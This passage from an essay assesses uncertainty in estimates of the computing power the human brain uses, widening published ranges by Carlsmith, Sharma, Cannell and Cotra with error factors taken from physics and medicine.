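Bailey's larger data set provides a check on the u = 1 column. Half the share of pairs that disagreed by more than three combined uncertainties is about 4% for medicine, particle physics and nuclear physics, 7% for physical constants and 12% for comparisons between laboratories, compared with 5% for u = 1. For gaps of more than five combined uncertainties, the halved share ranges from 1% in medicine to 6% in comparisons between laboratories, compared with 1% for u = 1. So u = 1 fits the fields with the fewest large disagreements and is too optimistic for the others. The comparison is rough because the gap between two measurements differs from the gap between a measurement and the true value.

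### The allowance in Carlsmith's own figures

Carlsmith gave a probability of under 10% that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. Every row of the table also gives a probability under 10% when u = 1, but only the 90% reading does when u = 3.

His appendix gives a fuller set of probabilities for one type of model, which has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. For this type, he gives a 60% probability to the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The table compares his probabilities with a bell curve that has the same central 60% range, and with that curve widened using u = 1.

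| FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith | Bell curve | Widened, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% | 19% | 22% |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% | 0.6% | 8% |

Carlsmith's upper tail contains about nine times as much probability as the bell curve's and slightly less than the widened curve's. He deliberately allowed for error. Part of the 20% between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ is for mistakes "not currently on my radar", and part of the 5% is for the possibility that the experts he trusted, and the assumptions they share, are misguided. Widening his figures as if they were a laboratory's margins of error would mostly repeat a correction he had already made.

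The limit method also provides evidence about the highest requirements, of a kind that energy and population forecasters didn't have. Its ceilings lie between 10¹⁹ and 7×10²¹ FLOP/s and depend on the brain's power supply, which neuroscientists know well. With u = 3 and the 68% reading, a 95% range would extend eight standard uncertainties either side, from 10⁻¹ to 10³¹ FLOP/s. The top is more than a billion times the highest ceiling, and the bottom is one operation every ten seconds, a rate a person could match by hand. The arguments behind the ceilings aren't conclusive, but they are good reason to doubt the 16% and 19% in the u = 3 column.

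### Ranges of one order of magnitude

Sharma gives 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with an uncertainty of at least one order of magnitude either way. If that is a 68% range, 10²¹ lies five standard uncertainties above the middle, and a normal distribution gives a chance of about one in 3.5 million that the true value is at least that high. Widening the range with u = 1 raises the chance to 1%, and u = 3 raises it to 8%. Carlsmith gave this possibility 5% for a detailed model of the brain, but a reader who took Sharma's range at face value would dismiss it. Sharma does call one order the minimum, and the same paper puts the highest published estimates at 10¹⁸, which is outside the range.

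Cannell's range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ shows a weakness in the method. The value 10²¹ lies 13 standard uncertainties above the middle of that range, and even u = 3 gives it a probability of only 0.4%. Multiplying stated uncertainties by a factor widens the most confident authors' ranges least in absolute terms, though these authors may have left out the most. If an author has ignored the choice of neuron model altogether, no factor taken from physics can account for that omission.

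### The lower side and the 10²⁴ FLOP lifetime figure

On the 68% reading, widening the range equally in both directions implies a 5% (u = 1) or 16% (u = 3) probability that 10⁹ FLOP/s or less would be enough to match the brain. That is Moravec's figure for edge and motion detection in the retina alone, so the lower tail seems too heavy. Carlsmith gives 15% to everything below 10¹³ FLOP/s. He thinks neurons may fire less than once every ten seconds on average, or that one FLOP could cover several spikes, and either would lower the compute needed.

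The lifetime figure is proportional to the brain estimate, so any error in that estimate carries over unchanged.

| Brain compute, FLOP/s | Lifetime total, FLOP | Chance of lying beyond this value (68% reading) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 5% below with u = 1, 16% with u = 3 |
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 27% below with u = 1, 35% with u = 3 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 50% either side |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 27% above with u = 1, 35% with u = 3 |
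| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 5% above with u = 1, 16% with u = 3 |

The range runs from 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train the image classifier ResNet-152, to 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

To forecast training requirements, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied the raw lifetime total of brain compute by a second distribution with a median of 1,000, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long upper tail. One reason she gave for this adjustment was that GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. She called the choice of median somewhat arbitrary.

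Cotra then removed most of the lower tail, reasoning that if 10²³ FLOP, about what AlphaStar's training used, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced it on a sliding scale between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but less than 5% of any other's. The same reasoning would remove more today, since training runs have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. But it applies only to the compute that training requires, so a brain might still perform as little as 10²² FLOP in a lifetime.

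Widening the brain estimate makes little difference to the lifetime anchor, because the second factor is much more uncertain. If the brain estimate has a standard uncertainty of two orders of magnitude and the second factor has five, their combined uncertainty is √(2² + 5²), or 5.4. With u = 1, the true uncertainty averages 1.8 times the stated one, which raises the brain estimate's uncertainty from 2 to 3.6 but the total only to 6.2. The anchors built on neural networks, however, magnify errors in the brain estimate. If the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, a difference of six orders of magnitude, their training requirements would rise by almost eleven.

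### What the answer depends on

The probability of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s runs from 1% to 19%, depending on the interpretation of the range and the value of u, and no data on brains can narrow this. Counting synapses resembles a laboratory measurement, which suggests u = 1. The FLOP needed per spike depends on software that nobody has written, so estimating it is more like forecasting, which suggests u = 3. The gene estimates fit neither value, because four of the six ranges missed by more than three standard uncertainties, and even u = 3 predicts that only about a third would. However, the six estimates shared data, so they are weak evidence on their own.

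The informal range causes a different problem because Carlsmith had already widened it by multiplying the extreme inputs together. This made it 1.6 times as wide as the 1.2 orders of magnitude either side that independent errors would give, which is close to the average factor of 1.8 for u = 1. Shlyakhter found a similar match in the benzene example, where multiplying every input's pessimistic value gave about the same risk as the 95th percentile with u = 1. Shlyakhter called this a coincidence and warned that multiplying the limits might not be cautious enough in other cases.

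On this view, it is fairest to read the synapse calculation's range as a 90% interval, since that also gives a standard uncertainty of 1.2 orders of magnitude. But this interval doesn't account for the most important possible error, which is that counting spikes at synapses is the wrong calculation.

The lower tail matters for an estimate of the least compute that could do the job, but not for an estimate of compute that is enough. The claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough stays true if 10¹⁰ is also enough. Carlsmith did not estimate the least compute. Paul Christiano told him that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are probably close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources, a claim Carlsmith didn't investigate. If Christiano is right, the least compute would be close to what the brain uses, and very low figures would be unlikely.

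### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to widen every stated range by a default factor. For each field, Bailey's data give the number of combined uncertainties needed to contain 95% of the gaps between measurements, which shows what factor would have worked.

| Data | Combined uncertainties containing 95% of gaps | Factor over the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.96 | 1 |
| Properties of stable particles | 2.5 | 1.3 |
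| Medicine | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| All particle physics | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Physical constants | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 9.0 | 4.6 |

Stable particles, which are often easier to study, need the smallest correction. Medicine, particle physics and nuclear physics need a factor of about two, as u = 1 implies, while the constants and the laboratory comparisons need about four, as u = 3 does. On a log scale, widening 10¹³–10¹⁷ by a factor of two gives 10¹¹–10¹⁹, and widening it by a factor of four gives 10⁷–10²³.

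Shlyakhter expected the objection that a default factor ignores the details of a particular study, and advised calculating the uncertainty by standard methods first, then applying the factor openly as a separate step so that a reader who disagrees can undo it. Shlyakhter also thought experts should often apply the factor themselves instead of leaving it to the people who use their estimates. Brain-compute estimates would benefit from the same practice, because a reader can't tell whether a range like 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ already includes an allowance for the unexpected.

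Giving each input to the synapse calculation its own distribution avoids widening them all by the same factor. If each input has a standard uncertainty equal to half its range, the synapse count and the firing rate can be widened by 1.8, the average for u = 1, and the FLOP per spike by 3.4, the average for u = 3. The uncertainties are then 0.9, 0.9 and 3.4 orders of magnitude, which combine to about 3.6. Even a bell curve that wide puts about 5% of its probability above 10²¹. Nearly all of the spread comes from the FLOP per spike, so better synapse counts would hardly change it.

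If the method leaves any input as a single number, the result looks more certain than it is. Cotra used distributions for the size of the model and the length of its training tasks, but fixed the size of the genome at 7.5×10⁸ bytes. She noted that this was the main reason the genome anchor's distribution was narrower than those of the neural network anchors. Hobbhahn raised the same problem with her fixed growth rates.

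Neither remedy covers the possibility that every method is wrong, so some forecasters set aside probability for it. Cotra gave a 10% chance that training transformative AI would take more FLOP than any of her anchors predicted. She thought 25% would be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. Someone who gives a narrow brain-compute range, such as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, could easily do the same. They could keep the range but add a 10% chance that simple models of the neuron leave out something essential, in which case the figure could be anywhere up to the limits set by the brain's energy supply.
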